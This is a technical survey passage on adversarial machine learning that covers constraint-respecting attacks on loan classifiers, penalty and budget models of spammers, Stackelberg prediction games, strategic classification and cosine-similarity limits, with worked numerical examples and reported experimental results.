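
I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Suppose a borrower asks for $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. The formula gives an instalment of $332.14. Suppose also that the lender offers only 36 or 60 months, and that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. An adversary that knows none of these rules changes three features to make the borrower look safer:

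| Feature | Original | After the attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Monthly interest | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Term in months | 36 | 45 | 36 |
| Instalment | $332.14 | $250.00 | $332.14 |
| Open accounts | 8 | 16 | 15 |
| Total accounts | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The term is 9 months from the nearest allowed value. With a term of 45 months the instalment should be $277.05, so it is off by $27.05. There is also one open account too many. The total penalty is 9 + 27.05 + 1 = 37.05. This sum mixes months, dollars and accounts, so which violation dominates depends on the units. It makes sense to rescale the features first.

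Repairing the record means changing the term to 36 months, reducing the number of open accounts to 15 and then recomputing the instalment. Recomputing the instalment before correcting the term would give $277.05, which is wrong for a 36-month loan.

The repaired record is valid, but the repair removes the lower instalment and much of the attack's effect. Choosing 60 months instead would have given an instalment of $222.44, even lower than the adversary wanted. The nearest valid record is therefore not always the best one for the adversary.

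The adversary could also get an instalment of $250 by asking for about $7,527. That record is possible because it obeys every rule, but the borrower now owes less and may be more likely to repay. If the original label was "will default", the record may need a new one.

Simonetto and colleagues found that repairing records after an attack failed in a similar way. A standard attack that ignored the rules fooled a neural network on 22% of the loan applications, but none of the altered records was valid. A solver then searched for a valid record close to each altered one. It found one for 2.4% of the applications, and the network classified all of those correctly. Subtracting penalties for breaking the rules from the adversary's objective during the attack raised the share of records that were both valid and misclassified to 9.85%. A slower search, which kept a population of candidate records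 and judged them on misclassification, distance and rule-breaking together, reached 97.48%.

Valid attacks therefore existed for nearly every application, but the first two methods missed them. This supports including the rules in the adversary's problem, where they can influence the search, instead of checking the answer against them afterwards.

### Repair layers

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a later attack that repairs the record at every step by recomputing any feature that an equation fixes, such as the instalment. On the loan data, one network classified 68.3% of the attacked records correctly under the earlier penalty method, but only 0.2% under the new attack. This drop can't be attributed entirely to repair, because the new attack also chooses its step size and starting point differently.

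Their formula applies the movement budget before the repair, so a repaired record can end up slightly outside the budget. The 2021 formula repairs the record first, so pulling it back within the budget can break a rule again. Both formulas need separate operations for closeness and validity.

Inequalities leave more choice than equations do, since many values may satisfy them. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, designed a repair layer for linear inequalities, which Dyrmishi's thesis explains with two numbers, a and b. The rules are that a is at least b and that b is greater than 5. The layer works in a fixed order, here a and then b:

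1. Before it handles any data, it derives what the rules imply for a alone, namely that a must also be greater than 5.
2. It moves a by the smallest amount that satisfies this derived rule.
3. It moves b by the smallest amount that satisfies the original rules, given the new a.

With a margin of 0.1 to keep values strictly above 5, the pair (7, 3) becomes (7, 5.1), and (3, 3) becomes (5.1, 5.1). Because of the derived rule, the layer never has to go back and change a after correcting b.

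Dyrmishi tested the layer on programs that learn to generate artificial records from real ones. For a dataset of intensive-care patients, between 78% and 99.9% of the artificial records broke at least one rule without the layer, depending on the generator, and none did with it. Repair could also make attacks more effective. For one generator adapted to produce attacks, it raised the success rate on home-credit data from 31% to 93%.

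The layer can't handle the instalment formula, which multiplies features and raises them to powers, so Dyrmishi left the loan data out of the attack experiments. Stoian and Giunchiglia extended the layer to if-then and either-or rules, but each part of a rule must still be linear. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes another approach, in which a logic solver checks an altered record against rules found in the data. If the record breaks any of them, the attack adjusts certain features until the record complies.

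Repair usually moves a record further from its starting point. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) measured this increase for the related task of finding a small change to a person's record that would reverse a decision about them. Enforcing the rules increased the distance by less than 10% on two datasets and by up to about 31% on a third. The same study tested four existing methods designed to produce plausible records. The records they generated resembled the data in general, but every one with valid categories and types was impossible because it broke at least one rule between features. On average, these records broke about four rules each.

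### What a single limit can express

A limit on distance or similarity expresses only one of the four requirements, closeness to the original. Benfield and colleagues say that their constraint can also prevent the data from becoming nonsensical or losing its original sentiment. This is true only to the extent that similar vectors represent messages with the same use, which they may not do when the messages differ by the words "do not".

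The limit doesn't guarantee that a changed input is possible, because an invalid record can be as close to the starting point as a valid one. It also doesn't guarantee that the input looks ordinary. When the starting point is spam, a small change leaves the message close to one that already looks suspicious. Measuring how ordinary an input looks requires comparing it with something other than the starting point. *GradCFA* (2026), for example, uses the distance to the nearest real records and adds separate rules for changes that can't happen.

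The adversary's problem can include more than one limit. A rule that a is at most b can be written as a − b ≤ 0, which has the same form as the condition g(X) ≤ 0. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) treats rules between features this way while looking for the smallest change that fools a classifier. Adding true rules always leaves the adversary at least one option, because the starting point comes from a real object and already satisfies them. Categories and either-or rules are harder to include in Benfield and colleagues' model, which needs constraint functions that vary smoothly.

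For a loan record, the learner can combine a limit on movement with a list of rules. For an email stored as an embedding, nobody has a list of rules that separates the vectors of real messages from other vectors. The learner therefore has to use the similarity limit as a proxy for purpose and possibility as well, and how well this works depends on the embedding.

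## Penalties and budgets on distance moved

The simplest measure of how much an adversary has changed a message is the distance between its new features and its old ones. A model can use this distance in two ways. A movement penalty adds a cost that grows with distance, and leaves the adversary to decide how far to go. A movement budget forbids any message that lies further than r from its starting point. For a single message, with ℓ for the adversary's loss at a given score, the two problems are:

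- Penalty: minimize ℓ(w·x) + (ρ/2)‖x − x⁰‖²
- Budget: minimize ℓ(w·x) subject to ‖x − x⁰‖ ≤ r

Here ‖x − x⁰‖ is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance and ρ is the penalty weight. Only the budget is a lower-level constraint, but either the penalty or the budget gives the spammer a best reply, which the unrestricted spammer didn't have.

### The response to a penalty

Brückner and Scheffer worked out the penalised adversary's reply. At its best point, the adversary can't gain from a small further move, so the benefit of moving exactly balances the cost. Writing ℓ′ for the slope of the adversary's loss, this means

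ℓ′(w·x) w + ρ(x − x⁰) = 0

and therefore

x = x⁰ + τw, where τ = −ℓ′(w·x)/ρ

The adversary moves the message straight along w, because a sideways move adds to the penalty without changing the score. It moves the message further when the loss is steeper and less far when the penalty is heavier. The formula doesn't give τ directly, because the slope depends on the score after the move.

In the running example, w = (1, 1), x⁰ = (2, 0) and the adversary's loss is log(1 + e^s) for a score s. The slope of this loss is σ(s), the spam probability. With ρ = 1, the final score satisfies s = 2 − 2σ(s), which gives s ≈ 0.67 and τ ≈ −0.66. The message moves a distance of 0.94 to (1.34, −0.66). Its spam probability is still 0.66, so a filter with a cut-off of one half blocks it. The adversary stops there because moving further would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the loss.

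The same formula explains why legitimate senders hardly change their messages in this model. Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders, honest and dishonest, as one player who wants low scores. A legitimate message that scores −3 is already on the flat part of the loss, so it moves only 0.06.

### Why there is one answer

The adversary's loss is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as the score rises. Each further step down in score therefore reduces the loss by no more than the last one did, while the squared penalty grows by more with each step. Once a step isn't worth taking, going further isn't either, so there is exactly one best point. Several emails might share the features of that point, but the filter gives them all the same score and the learner has the same loss on each, so the pessimistic rule for breaking ties makes no difference.

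Ties can occur again if the adversary's loss isn't convex. Suppose the adversary wants to maximize the learner's loss, with the same penalty, the filter has weights (2, 2), and the message starts with a score of 4. The adversary can move the message by 0.06, which lowers the score to 3.83, or by 2.77, which lowers it to −3.83. After subtracting the penalty, the adversary gains 0.02 from either move, more than from any other. But the learner's loss is 0.02 after the first move and 3.85 after the second, so the outcome depends on how the model breaks the tie.

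With a convex loss, the learner can replace the adversary's problem with the equation for τ. The bilevel program then becomes a single-level program whose variables are w and one τ for each message. It is still not convex in general, so standard solvers may find only a local optimum.

The derivation also requires every list of numbers to be the features of some real input. This is false in Brückner and Scheffer's experiments, where every word feature is 0 or 1 and an adversary that moves along w will usually produce fractions.

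### The 2011 spam experiments

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections of between 75,000 and 170,000 emails. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 emails, then tested it on later emails split into 20 periods. They repeated this with 20 training samples. They compared the methods by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. The table shows the number of periods in which the model with the logistic adversary was significantly better or worse than another method.

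| Compared with | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a standard classifier) | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Penalised worst-case adversary | 48 | 9 |
| Penalised adversary with a linear loss | 23 | 10 |
| Game in which both players move at once | 16 | 14 |

Modelling an adversary clearly helped, and an adversary with its own aims worked better than one whose only aim was to harm the learner. The near tie in the last row gives little evidence that letting the learner move first is what matters. The gains shrank as the training set grew. In the collection covering only about three months, most methods performed similarly, probably because the spam had little time to change.

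In a further experiment, Brückner and Scheffer counted the words that the simulated senders added or deleted. With a penalty weight of 4, the senders changed about 32 words in each spam message and 3 in each legitimate one. With a weight of 1,024, they changed fewer than 2 words per spam message and almost none in legitimate mail. The weight therefore has a large effect on what the learner trains against. Brückner and Scheffer chose it by cross-validation, testing each setting on held-back parts of the training sample. That sample contains only older emails, so it can't be used to measure how far later spammers will change their messages.

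### The response to a budget

Under a budget, the adversary wants the lowest score it can reach within a distance r. A move of length r changes the score by at most r‖w‖, and lowers it by that much only if it points directly away from w. The best reply is therefore

x = x⁰ − r·w/‖w‖

Any adversary that prefers lower scores makes this move, whatever its loss function. This move is the only best reply unless all the weights are zero. In the running example with r = 1, the message moves to (1.29, −0.71) and its score falls from 2 to 0.59.

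The learner can put this result straight into its own loss. For a spam message, the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−(w·x⁰ − r‖w‖)))

This is the ordinary logistic loss with r‖w‖ subtracted from the score. It is convex in w, so if all the adversary's messages are spam, the bilevel program reduces to a problem that standard methods solve reliably.

In *Optimal Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, Alfeld, Barford and Zhu solve a more general version in which the budget can be an ellipse and the model makes several predictions at once. They then ask what a defender gains by checking one feature so that the adversary can't falsify it. With a single score and a round budget, checking feature j reduces the largest possible shift from r‖w‖ to r√(‖w‖² − wⱼ²). In the running example, checking either feature reduces it from 1.41 to 1.

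Their experiments used models that forecast prices in ten futures markets from the previous five days. Checking the best single day reduced the worst-case damage by 78% to 97%. In every market the best day to check was the most recent one, which also had the largest weight. But for 10,000 randomly generated models, checking the day with the largest weight was best only about 55% of the time, and checking the most recent day about 49%.

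### When the learner changes the filter

For any one filter, a budget can reproduce a penalty exactly. If the penalised adversary moves 0.94, a budget of 0.94 leads to the same message. Brückner and Scheffer call the two formulations equivalent for their worst-case adversary. But the matching budget depends on w, which the learner is still choosing.

Suppose the learner doubles the weights to (2, 2). The filter still blocks the same messages, since doubling a score doesn't change its sign, but it assigns them higher confidence.

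| Weights | Limit | Distance moved | Score | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Penalty weight 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| (1, 1) | Budget 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| (2, 2) | Penalty weight 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (2, 2) | Budget 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.27 |

The penalised adversary moves further against the doubled filter because each unit of distance now lowers the score twice as much, while the budgeted adversary still moves 1. Doubling the weights therefore makes things worse for the learner under the penalty but better under the budget. Using a budget of 0.94 instead of 1 wouldn't make the two models agree, because the message would then score 1.35 against the doubled filter, compared with 0 under the penalty.

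The message starts 1.41 from the line where the score is 0, so an adversary with a budget of 1 can never reach it. The learner can therefore keep reducing its loss on this message by making the weights larger. In practice, the other messages or a separate penalty on large weights would limit how large the weights become.

Under a penalty, the distance moved also depends on the shape of the adversary's loss. Brückner and Scheffer's linear version uses the score itself as the loss, so the slope is always 1 and τ is always −1/ρ. Every message moves ‖w‖/ρ, which is 1.41 for the first filter and 2.83 for the second. Legitimate messages move as far as spam, which makes this version less realistic than the logistic one.

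### Limits on single features

A budget can also apply to each feature separately. If feature j may change by at most rⱼ, the adversary changes each feature by its limit in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by r₁|w₁| + r₂|w₂| + …. Setting rⱼ to 0 represents a feature that the adversary can't change. With a limit of 1 for each feature, the message in the running example moves to (1, −1), where its score is 0. That point is a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the start, so a Euclidean budget of 1 would exclude it.

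Another approach limits how many features change but not how far each one moves. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the adversary delete up to K features from each example by setting them to zero. The adversary removes those that contribute most to the correct answer. Suppose a filter gives "free" a weight of 2, "click" 1 and "thanks" −1.5. A spam message containing all three words scores 1.5. With K = 1 the adversary deletes "free" and the score falls to −0.5, and with K = 2 it also deletes "click" and the score falls to −1.5.

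This limit suits edits that are all or nothing, such as removing a word. It can also allow large moves. For example, deleting the first feature of (2, 0) moves the message a distance of 2, which is twice what a Euclidean budget of 1 allows. Because the adversary can only delete, the model leaves out spammers who add friendly words.

Globerson and Roweis turned the learner's problem into a convex one, although this version needs a separate set of variables for every training example. They tested their method on handwritten digits and spam, with small training sets and features deleted at random. Its error on digits rose more slowly than a support vector machine's as more pixels were deleted. On a public spam collection, it did better than the support vector machine even when nothing was deleted. On one author's own mail, it did better up to about 20 deletions, after which neither method was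 better than guessing the more common class.

These results show resistance to missing data more than to an opponent, because the deletions were random rather than chosen to cause harm. The researchers also picked K using held-out examples with the same number of deletions as the test, which a defender facing a new attack wouldn't have. The best K was often well below the true number of deletions, because a worst-case deletion does more damage than a random one. In one comparison of 4s and 7s with 50 pixels missing, the best K was 25.

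### Free-range and restrained attacks

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, compared a loose limit with a tighter one. Under the loose limit, a "free-range" adversary may move each feature a fraction C of the way to its smallest or largest possible value. Even with C = 1, the adversary must stay within the normal range of every feature, so the name is slightly misleading. If both features in the running example range from −3 to 3, C = 0.5 lets the adversary reach (−0.5, −1.5), with a score of −2. With C = 1 it reaches (−3, −3), with a score of −6.

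The "restrained" adversary has a target t, such as the average legitimate message, and may only move towards it. For each feature, it can cover at most this share of the gap:

A × (1 − B × |t − x⁰| / (|x⁰| + |t|))

A and B are constants between 0 and 1. A larger A allows more movement everywhere, while a larger B restricts features that are far from the target. The reasoning is that spam loses its value to the spammer as it becomes more like legitimate mail.

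If the target is (1, −1), with A = 1 and B = 0.5, the first feature has to go from 2 to 1, and the adversary can cover 83% of that gap. The second has to go from 0 to −1, and the adversary can cover 50% of that gap. The message ends at (1.17, −0.5) with a score of 0.67. The two gaps are equally wide, but the adversary can cover less of the second because that feature starts at zero. With B = 1, a feature that starts at zero can't move at all. If features count words, the adversary then can't add any word that the message lacks, though adding words is one of the easiest ways to fool a spam filter.

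Zhou and colleagues trained support vector machines against both adversaries, then attacked the test data by moving each malicious item a fixed fraction of the way towards a randomly chosen harmless one. The table shows accuracy on a collection of spam web pages, with B = 1 for the restrained adversary.

| Training | No attack | 30% of the way | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1% | 76.9% | 65.9% | 51.2% |
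| Restrained, A = 0.5 | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% |
| Restrained, A = 0.9 | 82.2% | 80.3% | 74.9% | 67.1% |
| Free-range, C = 0.1 | 81.4% | 79.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| Free-range, C = 0.5 | 68.4% | 64.9% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| Free-range, C = 0.9 | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |

In the last row, accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, as would happen if the model gave every page the same label. An adversary with no limits pushes the learner to the same result in the two-feature example. The restrained adversary produced better models here, though at the stronger settings they lost up to five percentage points of accuracy when there was no attack.

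The comparison may favour the restrained adversary. Although Zhou and colleagues say they designed the test attacks not to match either model, the attacks move towards harmless data, as the restrained adversary does. However, with their best settings, the two models performed almost equally well on a collection of spam emails whose classes were easier to separate.

### How a cost implies a budget

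A spammer who cares only whether a message arrives has no reason to react when a filter becomes more confident without blocking anything new. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies this kind of adversary, with examples including spammers and school applicants. A person receives 1 if the classifier accepts them and −1 if it rejects them, minus the cost c(x⁰, x) of changing their features from x⁰ to x.

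Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so someone who is already accepted changes nothing. Someone who is rejected makes the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, but only if it costs less than 2. The cost therefore implies a budget, which is the set of all x with c(x⁰, x) < 2.

If the cost is (ρ/2)‖x − x⁰‖², this means moving less than 2/√ρ, or less than 2 when ρ = 1. In the running example, suppose the filter accepts any message that scores 0 or less. The nearest such message is (1, −1), at a distance of 1.41 and a cost of 1, so the spammer sends it. The spammer sends the same message whether the weights are (1, 1) or (2, 2). Penalties and budgets led to conflicting conclusions earlier because the logistic adversary's possible gain grew with the weights. Here the gain is fixed, so the same budget applies to every filter. The cost still matters within that budget because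 it makes the spammer stop as soon as the message gets through.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to train the classifier when the cost of changing one's data is "separable". This roughly means that each state is assigned a number, and the cost of a change is the new number minus the old one. In their example, a school finds that children from homes with many books do well, and parents respond by buying books. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 40 books. The school should ask for 140. Families who have more than 100 will buy enough to reach 140, and those with 100 or fewer won't find it worthwhile. The school makes the right decision about every child, but some families who already qualified have to buy books they don't need.

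For spam, the penalty for a change can reflect how much less useful it makes the message to its sender, which distance captures only indirectly. Removing a link to malware then carries a large penalty because it defeats the purpose of the message. Rewriting a scam as a parcel notice that steals the same password carries no penalty, however far its features move. Hardt and colleagues used a penalty of this kind on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Their classifier beat a support vector machine even when the spammers made few changes and the assumed penalty was somewhat wrong.

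*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic because, for any two inputs, they allow at least one to be changed into the other at no cost, whereas a scammer who writes a new message from scratch has to do some work. The paper instead uses costs based on distances, as Brückner and Scheffer did. But efficient training is harder to guarantee when the cost isn't separable. Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard for some distance costs, so no efficient method works for every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) defines a local version of the optimum because the global one is intractable.

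A penalty can represent some rules about what is possible. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that a loan applicant can't change their date of birth, so the model gives any change to it an infinite penalty. The number of previous loans can only go up. The researchers warn that the altered records may still be unrealistic. In one alternative they describe, rejected applicants copy some values from other applicants chosen at random. Each copied value is real, but a record that mixes two people's values can still break the rules that connect the columns.

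### Squared losses and a global solution

The penalised game becomes much easier to solve when both players have squared losses. The adversary wants the model to predict z and minimizes (w·x − z)² + ρ‖x − x⁰‖². After its best move, the prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the target:

(w·x⁰ + a·z) / (1 + a), where a = ‖w‖²/ρ

In the earlier example, the surveyor values the flat at 580, in thousands of pounds, and the owner wants 640. The weights are −30 per kilometre to the station and 2 per square metre, so ‖w‖² = 904. With ρ = 904, a is 1 and the valuation ends halfway, at 610. The owner claims that the flat is 3 km from the station instead of 4 and barely changes the claimed floor area. The penalty makes this the single best claim, whereas without it infinitely many claims were equally good.

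That claim depends on the units. If the surveyor records the distance in metres, its weight becomes −0.03 and ‖w‖² is about 4. With ρ = 4, the valuation again ends at 610, but the owner now claims a floor area of 65 square metres instead of 50 and changes the distance by only about 20 centimetres, because a lie about location counts as a very large move when measured in metres. Euclidean budgets have the same problem, so the learner has to decide how to scale the features before either kind of limit is meaningful.

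The learner still has to choose w, and the formula above isn't convex in w. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) review earlier solutions in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*. In 2020, Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding showed how to find the global optimum by solving several dozen large convex problems. In 2021, a group including some of the 2022 researchers reduced this to a single problem. Their method could be more than 20,000 times faster, but it became slow with many features.

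Wang and colleagues then found a change of variables that removes the fraction. They define

u = 2w / (√ρ(1 + a)) and v = (a − 1)/(a + 1)

The prediction becomes (√ρ/2) u·x⁰ + ((1 + v)/2) z, which is linear in u and v. The new variables must satisfy ‖u‖² + v² = 1, so the learner's problem becomes ordinary least squares restricted to a sphere, for which efficient methods already existed.

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve this version by repeating three simple steps. The first solves a least-squares problem without the sphere constraint, the second moves the answer to the nearest point on the sphere, and the third applies a correction that brings the two answers together. The slowest calculation in the first step is the same every time, so the computer does it only once.

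On three real datasets, the results differed from the known global optimum by less than 0.01%. On sparse artificial data with 30,000 features and half as many examples, the method took 0.68 seconds, the best earlier method for the sphere took 1.35 seconds, and the 2021 method took 342 seconds. With three times as many examples as features, however, the earlier sphere method was faster, taking 2.8 seconds while the new method took 9.0.

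The proof of global optimality is less convincing than these results. Wei and colleagues show that the method approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, and they treat every such point as a global optimum. On a sphere, the worst point satisfies those conditions too, so the guarantee needs a further condition.

The change of variables also depends on the squared penalty. Under a budget, the owner would raise the valuation until it reached the target or had risen by r‖w‖. A budget of 1, with distance in kilometres, would again allow an increase of about 30. If the budget were large enough to overshoot 640, many different claims would produce a valuation of exactly 640, so the ties that the penalty removed would return.

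## Similarity thresholds and what they restrict

Straight-line distance suits features such as kilometres or word counts, but it may be a poor measure of change for the vectors that language models compute. In their 2025 classification paper, Benfield and colleagues limit the adversary by similarity instead. Every changed message Xᵢ has to satisfy

δ − d(Xᵢ, Xᵢ⁰) ≤ 0

where Xᵢ⁰ is the message's starting point, d measures how similar the two versions are, and the threshold δ is the lowest similarity that the learner allows. Each message has its own condition, so the adversary can't make up for a drastic change to one message by leaving another alone.

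The method accepts any smooth measure of similarity. For text, Benfield and colleagues choose cosine similarity:

d(x, x⁰) = x·x⁰ / (‖x‖ ‖x⁰‖)

Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones, and is 0 for vectors at right angles. Benfield and colleagues reason that an embedding places words with similar definitions at a small angle to each other, so a spammer who swaps words for synonyms keeps the similarity high. Brückner and Scheffer's method needs a strongly convex penalty, so it can't use this measure.

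Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, which makes sense for some representations of text, such as word counts, because pasting an email's text in twice doubles every count but adds nothing to the message. However, the filter's score depends on length, since doubling every feature doubles w·x. The constraint therefore leaves the adversary free to change the score by changing the vector's length.

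### A cone of allowed messages

In the running example, the starting point is x⁰ = (2, 0), so the cosine similarity of a message x is x₁/‖x‖ and the constraint becomes x₁ ≥ δ‖x‖. If a message satisfies this, so does every positive multiple of it, because both sides scale by the same factor. The allowed messages therefore form a cone around the line from the origin through x⁰. The threshold δ sets the cone's width. Messages can be up to 25.8° from x⁰ when δ is 0.9, and up to 53.1° when δ is 0.6.

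A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convexity matters here because convex problems are much easier to solve reliably. Benfield and colleagues state that this cone is not convex for any δ between −1 and 1, and their regression paper repeats the claim, but their proof covers only negative δ. It starts from a message on the edge of the cone for which x·x⁰ is negative, and on the edge the cosine similarity equals δ. Their illustration also uses a negative threshold, whereas their experiments use 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999.

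For thresholds of zero or more, the cone is convex. Multiplying the constraint by both lengths gives

δ‖x⁰‖ ‖x‖ − x·x⁰ ≤ 0

The length ‖x‖ is a convex function of x, and it stays convex after multiplication by a nonnegative number and subtraction of the linear term x·x⁰. The points where a convex function is at most zero form a convex set. (When δ is 0, this requires counting the zero vector as allowed, although its cosine similarity is undefined.) The argument fails when δ is negative. With δ = −0.5, for example, the adversary may choose (−1, 1.8) or (−1, −1.8), whose similarity to x⁰ is about −0.49, but not their midpoint (−1, 0), whose similarity is −1.

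At the thresholds used in the experiments, the adversary therefore minimises a convex loss over a convex set. The more serious difficulty is that this minimisation problem may have no solution.

### Shrinking and lengthening the message

Suppose the filter has weights (1, 1) and δ is 0.9. The lowest-scoring direction in the cone is (0.9, −0.44), and a message of length L in that direction scores 0.46L. Every allowed message has a positive score, so the adversary lowers its loss by shortening the message. The loss is 1.26 at length 2, 0.95 at length 1 and 0.72 at length 0.1. It approaches 0.69, its value at a score of 0, but can't reach it because the zero vector isn't allowed.

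Benfield and colleagues disregard the zero vector because it represents an empty message, which they expect to be too dissimilar to pass. But a vector that is almost zero can have a similarity of exactly 1 to the original. Even under the strictest threshold, δ = 1, the adversary can shrink (2, 0) to (0.02, 0), which lowers its spam probability from 0.88 to 0.505. If the filter has an intercept, shrinking the message moves the score towards the intercept instead of towards 0, so a filter with a negative intercept would let the shrunken message through.

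With δ = 0.6, the cone includes messages with negative scores. The lowest-scoring direction is (0.6, −0.8), where a message of length L scores −0.2L. The adversary now wants a longer message, because the score falls from −2 at length 10 to −20 at length 100. The adversary therefore has no best reply, and the learner's loss grows without bound, as it did with no constraint.

The point at which the adversary switches from shrinking the message to lengthening it depends on the angle φ between w and x⁰. If δ is greater than sin φ (0.71 in this example), every allowed message has a positive score. The threshold then limits the damage, because the learner's loss on the message can't exceed 0.69. Only a filter with zero weights had such a guarantee against an unrestricted adversary.

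Fixing the length of the message gives the adversary a best reply. A message with the same length as x⁰ and a similarity of exactly δ consists of δx⁰ plus a sideways part at right angles to x⁰, of length √(1 − δ²)‖x⁰‖. The adversary points the sideways part against the filter's weights, which gives a score of

δ(w·x⁰) − √(1 − δ²) √(‖w‖²‖x⁰‖² − (w·x⁰)²)

This is the lowest possible score unless the cone is wide enough to contain the direction −w. In the running example, the lowest score simplifies to 2δ − 2√(1 − δ²).

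| Threshold δ | Widest angle | Best message at length 2 | Score | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | (2.00, −0.09) | 1.91 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | (1.98, −0.28) | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | (1.80, −0.87) | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 53.1° | (1.20, −1.60) | −0.40 | 0.40 |

Only the last threshold lets this message past a filter with a cut-off of one half. With 512 features, a threshold near 1 can be less restrictive than the table suggests. At δ = 0.999, the adversary can push a message's score below zero if the angle between w and x⁰ is more than 87.4°. About two thirds of randomly chosen pairs of directions in 512 dimensions are that close to a right angle, compared with very few in a plane. A filter's weights and a spam message aren't a random pair, so the share of spam messages that close to a right angle with w is probably lower.

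When all messages have the same length R, a similarity threshold is also a movement budget, because

‖x − x⁰‖² = 2R²(1 − d(x, x⁰))

On vectors of equal length, cosine similarity ranks changes exactly as Euclidean distance does. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point this out for word vectors of length 1 in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. At length 2, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 is the same as a Euclidean distance budget of 0.89, and a threshold of 0.6 is the same as a budget of 1.79.

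Fixing the length loses convexity, because the points at a fixed distance from the origin don't form a convex set. Another option is to keep the cone and add a movement budget smaller than the length of x⁰. This keeps the set convex and excludes messages close to zero as well as very long ones. With δ = 0.9 and a budget of 1, the best reply is (1.18, −0.57), with a score of 0.61. The score with the budget alone was 0.59, so the threshold adds little in this case.

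### Rescaling a house

Leaving the length unrestricted has a larger effect in the house-price model. Benfield and colleagues predict the price as w·x, without an intercept, so the owner can reach a target z exactly by multiplying every feature of the true description x⁰ by z/(w·x⁰). If the target and the honest prediction have the same sign, the multiplier is positive and the similarity to the true description is 1, so no threshold can rule this out.

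Suppose a surveyor values a home at £8,000 per square metre of floor area plus £90,000 per bedroom. A flat of 50 square metres with two bedrooms is worth £580,000. An owner who wants a valuation of £640,000 can claim about 55.2 square metres and 2.2 bedrooms. An owner who wants £5.8 million can claim 500 square metres and 20 bedrooms, and this claim counts as identical to the truth under the constraint.

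An intercept changes which targets the owner can reach by rescaling. The earlier surveyor started from 600, and the features of the flat 4 km from the station contributed −20 in total. A valuation of 640 would require a contribution of +40, but rescaling can't change the sign of that contribution. An owner who only rescales can bring the valuation closer to 600 by shrinking both feature values, but can't raise it above 600.

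A limit on length rules out the 20 bedrooms but may still allow a large lie. If the owner of the 50-square-metre flat claims four bedrooms instead of two, the length of the vector grows by only 0.2% and the similarity is 0.9992, which passes even the strictest threshold in the experiments. The valuation rises from 580 to 760. The similarity is high because the floor area is a much larger number than the bedroom count. If the surveyor recorded the area in hundreds of square metres, the same lie would give a similarity of 0.993. Cosine similarity therefore depends on the units, as Euclidean distance does.

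Limits on each feature's range deal with both problems. If the surveyor counts the bedrooms and the owner can overstate the floor area by at most 10%, the highest possible valuation is 620. The owner then has a best reply, and the size of the lie no longer depends on how the surveyor scales the data.

Benfield and colleagues chose cosine similarity for regression because it had worked well for text. But the argument about words with similar definitions doesn't apply to floor areas and bedroom counts, because the owner lies about the size of those numbers.

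### Choosing the threshold

Benfield and colleagues suggest setting δ according to how aggressive the learner expects the adversary to be, with a low value for an adversary willing to make large changes and a high value for one who adds small amounts of noise to existing data. Their suggestion doesn't include specific values.

A learner who has both the original and the altered version of some attacks can measure the similarity between them. A single pair might be unusual, so using many is safer, for instance by setting δ low enough to allow 95 out of 100 known alterations. Benfield and colleagues acknowledge that an email provider is unlikely to have the earlier versions of a spam message. The pairs that a provider does manage to match will also tend to be the ones that look alike, so a threshold based on them would be too strict to allow for spammers who rewrite their messages completely.

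Without such pairs, the learner can use a grid search, which trains a model with each of several thresholds and keeps the threshold that performs best on other data. Benfield and colleagues combined their three thresholds with four sizes of the adversary's sample, from 1 to 10 messages, giving 12 settings. Like Brückner and Scheffer's cross-validation, the search will favour settings that suit old spam unless it compares them on data more recent than the training data.

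A grid search measures how well the filter performs, so somebody has to read the altered messages to check directly whether they still make sense. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which proposes a way to score attacks on misinformation detectors, assumes that a text very similar to the original keeps its label, because people would otherwise have to relabel every altered text. It still recommends a study with human annotators to find how much change is acceptable for each task.

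### The same number in different embeddings

The reworded scam email had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, so a threshold of 0.99 would allow it but a threshold of 0.999 would not. Many of the spam experiments used 0.999. Those experiments may still have allowed ordinary rewording, because the same two texts can have different similarities in different embeddings, and the experiments used vectors of 512 numbers while the example used vectors of 128.

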